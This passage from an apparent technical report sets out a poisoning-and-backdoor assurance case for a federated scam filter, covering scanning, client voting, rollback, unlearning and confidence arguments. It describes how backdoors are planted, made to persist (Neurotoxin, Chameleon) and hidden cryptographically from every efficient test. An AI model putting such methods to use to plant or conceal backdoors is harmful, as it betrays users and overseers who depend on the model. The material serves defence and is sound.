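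*Backdoor scanning* means searching a model for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne separate black-box audits, which probe the model's outputs, from white-box audits, which analyse its parameters, and consider both significantly underdeveloped. Some scanners use spectral methods, which look for a group of training examples that the model represents differently from others with the same label. These methods need the training data, so they suit the weekly classifier better than the shared model.

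A judge should ask how often the scanner finds backdoors that the developer planted to test it. Finding 20 out of 20 is still consistent with missing up to 14% of backdoors of the same kind, and it doesn't measure the miss rate for other kinds. If one version in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 90% of backdoors but also flags 5% of clean versions, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real. The developer therefore needs a second test after an alarm, such as searching for the trigger itself.

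### Letting clients test the shared model

The phones hold varied messages that the server can't see, which could make them good testers. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, propose a vote among clients in every round:

1. The server combines the updates as usual, then sends the new model to ten random clients, along with the last 21 versions it accepted.
2. Each client runs all the versions on its own labelled data. For each class, it counts how often the model misses members of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.
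3. The client checks whether these error rates changed in an unusual way between the last accepted version and the new one, compared with the changes between earlier versions.
4. Each client votes. If at least five vote to reject, the server discards the new model and keeps the previous one.

The method works with secure aggregation because nobody has to inspect individual updates. It also doesn't require the testers to know the trigger or have examples of it. Planting a backdoor tends to change the model's errors on ordinary data too, and the attacker can't easily prevent this on data that only honest clients hold.

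Andreina and colleagues tested this with a single malicious client that taught an image classifier to label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the testing clients held such pictures. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 as percentages, with ranges covering three ways of dividing the data between the server and the clients. The adaptive attacker knew the voting rules and adjusted the update until it passed the check on the attacker's own data.

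| Who votes | Clean models rejected | Ordinary attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server only | 11–19 | 0 | 0–33 |
| Clients only | 2–3 | 0 | 0–11 |
| Both | 3–4 | 0 | 0 |

The results depended on the look-back setting, which determines how many past versions the clients compare. On FEMNIST, where the attacker made the model misread a whole class of characters, reducing it from 20 to 10 caused the method to miss every attack. On CIFAR-10, raising it to 30 caused the clients alone to miss 60% of attacks in one configuration. A developer would have to tune the look-back setting on its own system, using attacks that resemble the real ones.

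The method also assumes that few testers are malicious. In the worst case, about half the honest clients misjudged a poisoned model, so the vote can tolerate only about three malicious clients among the ten. If an attacker controlled 1% of the example system's phones, the chance of four or more malicious clients in one vote would be about 2 in a million, or about 2% over 10,000 rounds.

Other features of the example system make the method less suitable. A scam filter with two classes gives each phone only two separate error rates to compare, while a ten-class image model gives 20. A phone with 20 labelled scams can measure its miss rate only in steps of 5 percentage points. The past versions of a 10-megabyte model take up about 200 megabytes, or perhaps 20 with compression. Clients in the experiments could keep old versions between votes, but a phone that takes part once every four years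 would have to download them all.

The experiments used an attack that planted the whole backdoor in one round. An attacker who spreads it over hundreds of rounds would change the error rates much less each time, and the accepted versions would gradually incorporate the attacker's changes. The tests also predate attackers such as the one in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, who sees every honest update before sending a malicious one. The high detection rates are therefore not good evidence that the method would catch a slow or well-informed attacker. A hospital consortium is a better place to try the method because each member has more data and participates frequently.

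### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners will not catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

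"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, which differ in what the tester can see. The first concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The malicious trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Since only the holder of the secret key can sign, no efficient test will find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

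The construction works for any model. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as nearly all modern cryptography does. But it isn't designed to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the model's parameters.

The second result covers a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that sets the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the last. The malicious trainer follows the method exactly on the correct data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. To distinguish these from truly random numbers, the tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe those problems are infeasible and use them as the basis for encryption meant to resist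 quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple kind of network, under a different assumption.

The attacker activates this backdoor by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can use the backdoor too. The signature version does not have this weakness.

In both theorems the attacker is the trainer, who controls the whole process, so they don't show that a user who files false reports or a phone that sends bad updates can plant such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable in the second sense, because spectral methods can find traces of them. They call the second result a proof of concept, and it doesn't cover large networks in which training adjusts every layer.

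For the example system, the theorems therefore matter most for the bought base model and for insiders who control training. A supplier could deliver a model that passes every feasible test but contains a backdoor. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build a network that ordinary gradient-based training does not change.

Two defences against backdoors don't depend on detecting them. In the first, the buyer requires proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program, and also supplies or verifies the random numbers used in training. This takes a lot of computation and is much harder to apply when the supplier also designs the training method. The second is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers, which cancels backdoors that rely on very small changes to the input. It fails if the attacker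 can make changes larger than the noise, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

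## Detecting, rolling back and removing poison after release

Some poison may get past the caps, the pipeline checks and the promotion test, so the assurance case also has to show that the developer will find and remove it before it does too much harm. The amount of harm depends on how long the poisoned version stays in use and how many messages it affects.

### Estimating exposure

A simple estimate combines the two:

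exposure = (days to detect + days to restore) × affected inputs a day

If the example system's 2,000,000 users each receive ten messages a day and 2% of these are scams, they receive 400,000 scams a day. The filter normally misses 10% of them, and users report one in 20 of those missed, or 2,000 a day. The table compares three attacks. Its times are assumptions, and detection is assumed to take longer for attacks that add fewer reports.

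| Attack | Extra scams missed a day | Extra reports a day | Days to detect | Days to restore | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage (5 points more scams missed) | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Backdoor, used heavily | 5,000 | 250 | 5 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Backdoor, used sparingly | 200 | 10 | 180 | 1 | 36,200 |

The sparing backdoor lets through only 1% as many scams each day as the general attack, but almost as many in total. Restoring service in half a day would cut exposure from the general attack by a quarter, but exposure from the sparing backdoor by only 0.3%. Promising to withdraw a bad version within 24 hours of a confirmed report, as suggested earlier, therefore does little against a backdoor that nobody notices.

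Phones that update slowly add to the shared model's exposure. If a fifth of phones take a week to install the restored version and the rest install it at once, the exposure grows by 1.4 days' worth of affected messages. The developer should replace all these assumptions with times measured in drills, and use the slowest drill rather than the average.

### Noticing the poison

Ten extra complaints a day go unnoticed among 2,000, but they share the trigger. If software grouped complaints by unusual shared phrases and alerted staff when a group reached 30, it would flag the sparing backdoor after three days and reduce exposure from 36,200 scams to 800. This works less well if the trigger is a common phrase or a combination of features.

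A drift alarm detects changes in the model's overall results. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes an automatic version for federated learning. If the model's estimated loss exceeds the previous round's loss times a set factor, the server discards the round and returns to the last approved checkpoint. With a factor of 1.1 and a previous loss of 0.20, the server would roll back if the new loss exceeded 0.22. An attacker who raised the loss by 1% a round would never trigger the alarm, so the alarm also needs a fixed baseline, as the promotion test does.

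Even a fixed baseline can miss a backdoor. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulated four agencies training a model to recognise crimes in surveillance video. One agency taught it to treat crimes filmed in low light as normal. When that agency attacked only intermittently, ordinary accuracy fell by 1.7% on average, less than its usual fluctuation of 2–3%. At the attack's peak, the model missed 57% of the low-light crimes, though even a clean model would probably miss some in dark footage. Attacking continuously raised the share missed to 77% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.5%, enough to set off an alarm.

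The developer can also test the live model on sensitive inputs every day. For the scam filter, staff could write new scam messages imitating each of the 40 banks, add phrases from recent complaints and run the messages through the live version. Unlike the promotion test, these checks can use phrases that first appeared after the release.

### Deciding to stop learning

After an alarm, the developer can stop training, withdraw the current version, or both. Stopping training keeps more poison out and prevents the attacker from refreshing a backdoor, but it also delays learning about new scams. If skipping one weekly release made the filter miss 0.5 percentage points more scams, 2,000 more would get through each day, a tenth of the harm from the general attack in the table. The developer can therefore reasonably pause training on suspicion alone and ask for stronger evidence before withdrawing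 a version.

If training is easy to pause, an attacker could keep interrupting it by setting off false alarms. The plan should state who may pause training, on what evidence, and when someone must review the decision. It also needs to work at weekends, which is when OpenAI recognised the problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Staff should save the suspect model version and its training records before changing anything. If they know the trigger phrase, they can block it by hand within minutes while they look for a clean version. The attacker may have planted other triggers, so blocking one phrase is only a stopgap.

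### Rolling back to a clean version

*Rollback* means replacing the current model with an earlier version. It removes the poison only if that version predates the attack. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that a server often can't simply roll back because it doesn't know in which round the attack began.

In the earlier example, staff discovered in week 30 that the weekly classifier had learned from false reports since week 10. If each version starts from the previous one, they have to return to version 9, which lacks 21 weeks of learning about new scams. If the attacker started in week 4, version 9 is poisoned too. Lineage records identify the versions that used a known bad report, but they don't reveal false reports that nobody has found.

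Slow poisoning makes it harder to tell when the attack began. Once staff know the trigger, they can test it on every stored version. They might find that it works 90% of the time in the newest version, 20% in one from three months ago and 5% in one from six months ago. The filter misses some scams anyway, so the 5% could be ordinary error or the beginning of the backdoor. The safest version to restore is one from before the attacker's first known contribution, preferably one that has been fully audited.

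The developer also has to keep old versions long enough. If it stores only the last ten weekly versions, an attacker who waits eleven weeks before using a backdoor leaves the developer with no clean version. All 10,000 checkpoints from a year of training a 10-megabyte shared model would take up only 100 gigabytes, so storage is a poor reason to delete them. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) proposes repairing a federated model from a fixed window of stored updates. If the server detects a malicious client in the first window, it has no earlier values to refer to, so the method switches to a modified formula.

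### Whether poison fades

If further training on clean data reliably removed backdoors, the developer could exclude the attacker and continue training. To test this, researchers measure a backdoor's *lifespan*, the number of rounds it keeps working after the attacker leaves. The usual threshold for "working" is a 50% success rate.

Backdoors fade because honest clients' updates overwrite the parameters that hold them. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) showed how an attacker can slow this down. The attacker finds the parameters that changed most in the previous round's combined update and plants the backdoor in the others. In a word-prediction task, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds, while that of Neurotoxin's backdoor stayed above 50% for 67. At the example system's pace of 27 rounds a day, those lifespans would be about 10 hours and two and a half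 days.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the clean data. *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model label green cars as dogs. Honest clients' pictures of other cars help erase it, because they resemble the poisoned pictures but have the correct label, while honest pictures of dogs help preserve it. The paper's attack makes the model represent the poisoned pictures more like the target class and less like the original one, which extended backdoors' lifespans by a factor of 1.2 to 4. Dai and Li still expect every such backdoor to fade eventually. By the same logic, a backdoor for scams imitating a small bank might last longer, because few honest users have examples of similar scams that would correct it.

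Backdoors lasted much longer in later tests. Dao and colleagues let attackers poison a CIFAR-10 model for 300 rounds, then trained it on clean updates for another 300. The table shows how many clean rounds each backdoor stayed above 50%, with 299 meaning that it lasted the whole test.

| Trigger | Plain averaging | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch of pixels | 263 | 6 | 20 |
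| Unusual images | 0 | 26 | 15 |
| Optimised against the model (A3FL) | 299 | 92 | 292 |
| Optimised against the model (IBA) | 299 | 299 | 299 |

Optimised triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time even before any poisoning, so we can't expect clean training to remove their whole effect. Dao and colleagues also found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon worked less well when the malicious clients had different data. When the server applied more of each combined update, the model acquired backdoors faster but also lost them faster.

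*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a backdoor that remained effective for over 1,000 rounds after the attackers left. However, stronger backdoors don't necessarily last longer. In one setting Kaur and colleagues tested, the backdoor from continuous attacks fell below 25% after 53 rounds, while intermittent attacks, which were harder to notice, left a weaker backdoor that took 250 rounds to fall that far.

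Further training on clean data can also harm the model's ordinary performance. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), researchers trained a poisoned robot-control model on clean data for 5,000 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell from 86.4% to 73.4%, but the robot's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, make the best case for relying on fading. In their system, a model's owner picks one outside trainer at random for each step, verifies about 10% of the steps, and penalises trainers caught cheating. They prove that an attacker's chance of success approaches zero over time, but they assume the attacker doesn't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps. The example system's classifier is released weekly, so an attacker could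 time false reports to arrive just before each release.

The developer can measure how quickly backdoors fade by planting several kinds in a test copy of the model and continuing to train it on clean data. Even a good result would apply only to the backdoors tested, so the assurance case shouldn't count on fading to shorten the exposure time.

### Retraining without the bad source

Retraining from a clean starting point removes poison completely if the developer leaves out every poisoned example. If some remain, a backdoor can return, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion*. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples didn't remove the harm. If an attacker files 1,500 false reports and staff find 80% of them, 300 remain, which could be enough for a backdoor.

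A complaint about one wrong answer can help staff find the poisoned training examples behind it. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that starts from one affected input and estimates how much each training example influenced the model's answer. Altering the input sharply reduces the influence of poisoned examples but doesn't consistently reduce that of clean ones. The developer can then retrain without the examples whose influence fell sharply. The method worked against three attacks on image models.

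The weekly classifier is small enough to retrain from scratch. For the shared model, repeating a year's 10,000 rounds at the normal pace would take another year. FedRecover is meant to reduce this cost. The server stores every model and every client's updates. After someone identifies the malicious clients, the server repeats the training without them, but estimates most of the honest updates itself:

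estimated update = stored update + curvature × (recovered parameter − original parameter)

Suppose a phone originally sent an update of 1.0 when a parameter was 3.0, and the parameter is 2.5 at the same round of the repeated training. If the estimated curvature is 0.4, the estimated update is 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.8. To keep errors from building up, clients compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, the last five, and every tenth round in between. They also do so whenever an estimate is unusually large.

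With 40 of 100 clients malicious, FedRecover cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%. This matched full retraining and saved the clients 88% of the work. FedRecover can tolerate some undetected attackers, but with plain averaging it did worse than retraining when the developer missed 40% or more of the attackers. Cao and colleagues estimate that it would need about 100 terabytes of storage for a million clients taking part in 100 rounds each.

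Storage is a smaller problem for the example system, whose 500,000 updates a year would take 5 terabytes. But FedRecover estimates curvature from several exact updates by the same client, and each phone takes part only once every four years. The server would also have to store individual updates under stable identities, which conflicts with the privacy measures described earlier. FedRecover is therefore better suited to a consortium of hospitals.

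### Removing poison without retraining

*Machine unlearning* methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, with less computation than retraining. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* under generous conditions: each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None matched retraining across the attacks.

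The simplest method, continued training on the clean data, worked fairly well against untargeted poison. When 1,250 of 50,000 images were poisoned, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But continued training typically left targeted poison in place, so a developer who checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple models. Poisoned examples move the model further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more computation. They also move it in directions that clean data hardly affect, so removal has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

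*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, similar method for federated models. The method averages each malicious client's last ten updates, adjusts the result to be as harmful as possible on a small clean dataset, and subtracts it from the model. Ordinary training with the honest clients then repairs the remaining damage. The table gives the paper's results for a digit classifier with six malicious clients out of 20, where the backdoor originally worked 99.8% of the time.

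| Method | Backdoor success (%) | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method, FAUN | 0.5 | 97.3 | 124 |
| FedRecover | 0.5 | 90.4 | 744 |
| FedEraser | 1.1 | 91.8 | 490 |
| Crab | 0.8 | 93.7 | 338 |
| Full retraining | 0.3 | 97.8 | 406 |

FedRecover took longer than full retraining here, but its own evaluation measured the work it saved clients, not total time. FAUN's results are promising, but it assumes the developer has identified every malicious client, and the test used a simple white square as the trigger. *FedUP* (2025), which removes malicious clients' influence by pruning the model, also relies on a detector to identify them. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success against poison varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

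Removing training data can activate an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, then activates the poison by asking the developer to delete the second group. The developer should therefore treat a repaired model as a new version, run the full promotion test on it, and also test it with the trigger that exposed the attack.

### When to reopen the case

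Some events can undermine the case even if nobody has found poison. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording, for each unresolved defeater, how the developer monitors it, what would prompt a new evaluation and what risk remains. For the example system, the events that prompt a new evaluation could include the following.

| Event | What it may invalidate | What to do |
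|---|---|---|
| Launch in a new country or language | Measured heterogeneity, the root dataset and subgroup tests | Recruit local volunteers and repeat the measurements |
| New aggregation rule, setting or round size | The bound of 0.92 standard deviations and the attack tests | Recalculate the bound and repeat the tests |
| Leaked attestation key | The cost of false identities and the limit of 2,000 bad phones | Reject the key and count the phones that enrolled with it |
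| Newly published attack | The claim that the developer tested the strongest known attacks | Reproduce it on a test copy, adapted to the system's defences |
| Confirmed poisoning, or a failed recovery drill | The control that failed and the exposure estimate | Find the cause and revise both |

Each event needs an owner, a deadline and a rule for whether training continues in the meantime. Suppose a key leaks and 30,000 phones, 1.5% of those enrolled, have enrolled with it. If an attacker controlled them all, the attacker's share would be well above the 0.65% at which the chance of a bad round reaches 1% a year. The server should stop selecting those phones until staff have investigated, even though some of them probably belong to honest users.

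A list will miss events nobody foresaw, so the case also needs a fixed review date. At each review, someone outside the training team should compare the current system, its users and recent attacks with those the case describes.

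## Putting the argument together

The developer of the example system now has limits on attackers, test results and recovery drills, and has to connect them in one argument. A published case that covers poisoning from start to finish is hard to find, so the developer has to build one from general methods. Gohar and colleagues searched 20 years of literature for safety arguments with recorded defeaters and found only six. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports that the road-vehicle standard ISO 21434 requires cybersecurity arguments, but the closest published work on AI concerns other dangers. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) covers attacks on language models, mainly through crafted inputs, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) covers models that hide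 their real aims and models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction.

### The argument for the scam filter

Suppose the developer has settled on this design. The server combines updates in protected hardware, using a trimmed mean that tolerates 5 bad phones in 50. Each attested phone supports one identity and one account. Each account can file one report a week, and the developer trains on reports from a random fifth of the accounts. Each week's classifier starts from the last audited version. Suppose also that the system passed every test and drill listed below.

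The top claim is that, in any 12-month period, outsiders who know the defences can't cause the release of a version that breaks the harm limits if they control at most 2,000 of the 2,000,000 phones and at most 500 of the reports in any week's training data. Under these limits, a released version tested on the same messages as the audited version may miss at most 2 percentage points more of all scams, and at most 5 points more of the scams that imitate any one of the 40 listed banks.

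The cap and the draw shrink a week's training data from 100,000 reports to about 12,000, so 500 false reports make up 4% of the total instead of 0.5%. The attack tests have to use the higher share.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Client updates: no round has more than 5 bad phones, and each parameter of the combined update stays within 0.92 honest standard deviations of the honest mean | A 1 in 6.5 million chance of a bad round in a year; the theorem for the trimmed mean; attack tests with 2,000 bad phones | One phone supports only one identity |
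| 2. Message texts: crafted texts with correct labels don't push the classifier past the harm limits | Removal of near-duplicates; attack tests with correctly labelled poison | The tests resemble what a skilled attacker would write |
| 3. Labels: at most 500 false reports enter a week's training | The cap and the draw, which let in about 400 from 2,000 phones; staff labels for every report about a small bank | One phone supports only one account |
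| 4. Outside datasets: training reads only the copy that staff checked | The approved hash; a drill in which an altered file stopped the run | Staff would notice bad examples |
| 5. Bought base model: the model is the one the supplier signed, and it meets the harm limits | Both signatures; the developer's own tests | The supplier is honest |
| 6. Staff and tools: no single person or software library can alter data, code, tests or the model unnoticed | Two approvers' signatures; approved hashes; the altered-label drill | The approvers don't collude |
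| 7. Release check: a version that breaks the harm limits doesn't get released | The comparison with the audited version, using 1,000 scams per bank | Attackers can't alter the test messages, which staff collect separately |

The sub-claim about staff and tools covers insiders, whom the top claim leaves out. The other sub-claims still depend on it, because anyone who can edit the training program can remove the trimmed mean. Message texts need their own sub-claim because a cap on false reports doesn't limit what scammers write.

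Dividing the argument by route works only if the list of routes is complete. In Assurance 2.0, a strict method for building and checking assurance cases, such a condition is called a *side-claim*. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that when an argument goes hazard by hazard, the side-claim has to state that the developer found all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. For the filter, the evidence for the side-claim would be the list of routes made by working backwards from the model file, and tests of attacks that use two routes at once.

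The next table records the main defeaters. "Answered" means that the developer has shown the doubt to be unfounded, or has removed it by changing the system or the argument. "Accepted" means that the doubt remains but the developer has justified tolerating it.

| Defeater | What it puts in doubt | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small weekly losses add up | Release check | Answered | The test compares every version with the audited one |
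| Attackers' phones are available more often than honest ones | Client updates | Answered | The server draws from all enrolled phones and waits for those it picks |
| Honest phones differ too much for the theorem about the finished model | Client updates | Answered | The case uses theory only for single rounds |
| A leaked attestation key lets one attacker enrol many false phones | Client updates, labels | Accepted | The server rejects revoked keys and ignores each new phone for 30 days, but a leak can stay secret for longer |
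| An intruder attacks the protected hardware physically | Client updates | Accepted | The intruder would have to get into the data centre |
| Two approvers collude | Staff and tools | Accepted | Signed records would identify both |
| Some small banks attract fewer than 1,000 different scams | Release check | Open | The test can't support the 5-point limit for them |
| A backdoor's trigger never occurs in the test messages | Any claim that there is no backdoor | Open | Neither the theorem nor the test covers it |
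| The supplier hid a backdoor in the base model | Any claim that there is no backdoor | Open | It may be impossible to find by testing |
| The server can't trace one phone's influence | Any claim that staff can remove that influence | Open | The phones' data and updates leave no record |

The developer can find more defeaters by questioning each claim, piece of evidence and inference in turn. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls these rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters, respectively. A backdoor hidden by the supplier would rebut the claim that the filter has none. Test messages taken from user reports would undermine the release check's evidence. A trigger that never occurs in the test messages would undercut the inference from a passed test to a clean model.

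### When one compromise defeats several defences

The guarantee for client updates holds only if each round includes at most 5 bad phones, the most the trimmed mean can tolerate. This requires a limit on how many bad phones are enrolled. That limit depends on attestation, which works only if the server rejects leaked keys.

If a factory key leaked and the server kept accepting it, an attacker could enrol enough false phones to make up 10% of the total for about $22,000, at the assumed price of $0.10 per account. About 38% of rounds, or ten a day, would then contain more than 5 bad phones, and the guarantee would not cover those rounds. The false phones could also file reports, so the limit on false labels would fail too.

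It is therefore wrong to treat the enrolment check and the trimmed mean as two independent layers and multiply their failure rates. Suppose each fails in 10% of years, and in 8% of years the cause is a leaked key that defeats both:

If the failures were independent, both would fail in 10% × 10% = 1% of years.

With the shared cause, both fail in at least 8% of years.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a similar warning in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. If an assessor has 49% confidence in each of two supporting arguments, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence in the combination. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both arguments address the same concerns, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore make independence a side-claim that the developer has to defend. In their example, 95% confidence from testing and 90%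 from a separate analysis of the code combine to 99.5%. With only 90% confidence that the two are independent, the result drops to 89.5%, lower than for testing alone.

Redundancy can even make errors worse. Gohar and colleagues describe a drone that combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. The safety argument depended on the sensors backing one another up, but when they were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors.

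The developer can look for such problems by listing each serious compromise and the defences that would remain.

| Compromise | Defences that fail together | Defences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked attestation key | Limit on bad phones, trimmed mean's guarantee, cap on reports | Staff labels for small banks, release check |
| Control of the training platform | Checks on data and code, the platform's signature on the model | Release check, if it runs on a separate system |
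| Write access to the test messages and pass marks | Release check | Limits on phones and reports |
| Poisoned base model | Signatures, because the supplier signed the poisoned file | Release check for ordinary accuracy |

The release check remains as a defence in three of the four rows, but it barely protects against backdoors. After a key leak, an attacker who plants a backdoor in the shared model may therefore face no effective defence until users complain. Comparing updates with a root dataset would add a defence that doesn't depend on the number of false phones, although attackers have got past that method too.

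All the conditions in a chain have to hold, so they combine differently from layers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, considered a plan for taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. They had 48% confidence that monitoring would detect every new attack within a day, 81% that staff would then revise the safety case in time, and 56% that they would then take the system offline within a day. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it is correct to multiply them, which gives 22%.

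### Stating confidence

Assurance 2.0 checks the logic of a case before assigning any numbers. An unresolved defeater leaves its target claim unsupported, along with every claim that relies on that claim. If investigation confirms the defeater, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. That risk depends on how likely the developer is to be wrong about the doubt and on the worst that could then happen. The risks from accepted doubts also add up, so a case might be acceptable with ten minor doubts but not with a hundred.

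Under these rules, the filter's top claim is unsupported because the release check can't show that the 5-point limit is met for some small banks. The developer has to collect more test scams, set a looser limit for those banks or remove them from the claim. The other open defeaters concern backdoors and tracing phones, which the top claim doesn't cover. The leaked key is an acceptable doubt for the top claim because the release check would still catch ordinary harm, but it wouldn't be acceptable for a claim about backdoors.

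Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. One of the measures they use for the strength of that link is

weight of evidence = log(chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

With 1,000 test scams per bank, a version as good as the audited one passes the release check 98% of the time. One whose miss rate for one bank's scams is 5 percentage points higher passes about 5% of the time. The better version is about 20 times as likely to pass, so a pass is good evidence that a version meets the limit. But a version with a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the test messages can pass as often as a clean one, and then a pass is no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

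Deriving one score for the whole case from such ratios is much harder to justify. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. In one example, they cut confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, and the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A developer using that method could overlook most of the ways an attacker could poison training, and the score would barely fall.

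Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such methods skip the logical check, which would have rejected an argument with such a doubtful list. They have nevertheless stopped recommending their two earlier formulas for general use. Barrett and colleagues had applied those formulas to a seven-part fragment of a safety case and found that 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each part. Few of the filter's sub-claims could justify that much confidence, since several depend on guesses about what attackers will do.

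The developer should therefore report confidence mainly as a list of assumptions and unresolved doubts. Numbers are still useful for comparing two designs or finding the weakest part of an argument. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) states that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement".

A list of doubts is useful only if each entry is specific. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". Their Defeater Cards, a template based on 46 papers, organise each entry around six questions. A card for the leaked key might look like this.

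| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Puts in doubt the limit of 2,000 bad phones, the guarantee for each round and the cap on reports |
| Why | With a leaked key, 20,000 identities cost about $2,000 instead of about $1 million |
| Who | A security engineer from outside the training team raised it |
| When | From the leak until the server rejects the key |
| Where | The enrolment server, for phones whose keys were installed at the factory |
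| How | Daily check for revoked keys, 30-day wait for new phones, alarm on sudden enrolments; a leak that stays secret for longer remains a risk |

A full set of cards can still mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. A judge should therefore ask someone independent to list the defeaters before reading the developer's list.

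### The claim in three strengths

Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a very strong claim with low confidence or a weaker one with higher confidence. The developer of the filter has three main options:

1. Against accuracy loss: "Within the limits on phones and reports, no attack causes the release of a version that misses over 2 percentage points more of all scams than the audited version."
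2. Against targeted change through known routes: "Within the same limits, nobody can use a listed route to make the filter miss over 5 points more of the scams that imitate a listed bank or contain a chosen phrase."
3. Against any backdoor: "No released version contains a backdoor, whoever planted it."

The evidence can support the claim about accuracy loss, given the assumptions in the table. The release check measures this loss directly, using messages that attackers didn't supply. The limits on phones and reports matter less here, but without them an attacker could spoil every new version and prevent the filter from being updated.

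The evidence supports only part of the claim about targeted change. The 5-point limit holds for banks with about 1,000 test scams. For chosen phrases, the developer can report only that the attacks it tried at the stated limits failed, and it should list those attacks. The limit of 500 false reports isn't reassuring by itself, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in much larger models.

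The evidence can't support the claim of protection against any backdoor, and more testing of the same kind wouldn't help. The developer can instead promise to withdraw a bad version within 24 hours of the first confirmed report, and use recovery drills as evidence that it can keep that promise.

### Ten hospitals instead of two million phones

In a consortium of ten hospitals, one compromised member makes up 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. A trimmed mean set to tolerate one bad hospital in ten has the same proven *ν* of 0.84 as one set to tolerate 5 bad phones in 50, but random selection no longer dilutes the attacker. If a second hospital is compromised, every round falls outside the guarantee. Setting the trimmed mean to tolerate two bad hospitals raises *ν* to 2.67.

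The argument therefore depends on how likely two hospitals are to be compromised in the same period. If each has a 2% chance per year and the events are independent, the chance of two or more is 1.6%. But if several hospitals share a records software supplier, one intrusion there could reach them all. A judge should ask for a list of shared suppliers before accepting the 1.6%.

With so few members, the consortium can use some defences that are impractical for phones. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) proposes training a separate model on each possible group of clients and taking a majority vote. Ten hospitals form 45 pairs. Two bad hospitals would affect 17 of those pairs, so they couldn't overturn a result on which the other 28 models agree. Three would affect 24 pairs, which is a majority. But each model learns from only two hospitals, so the consortium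 would have to check how much accuracy this loses.

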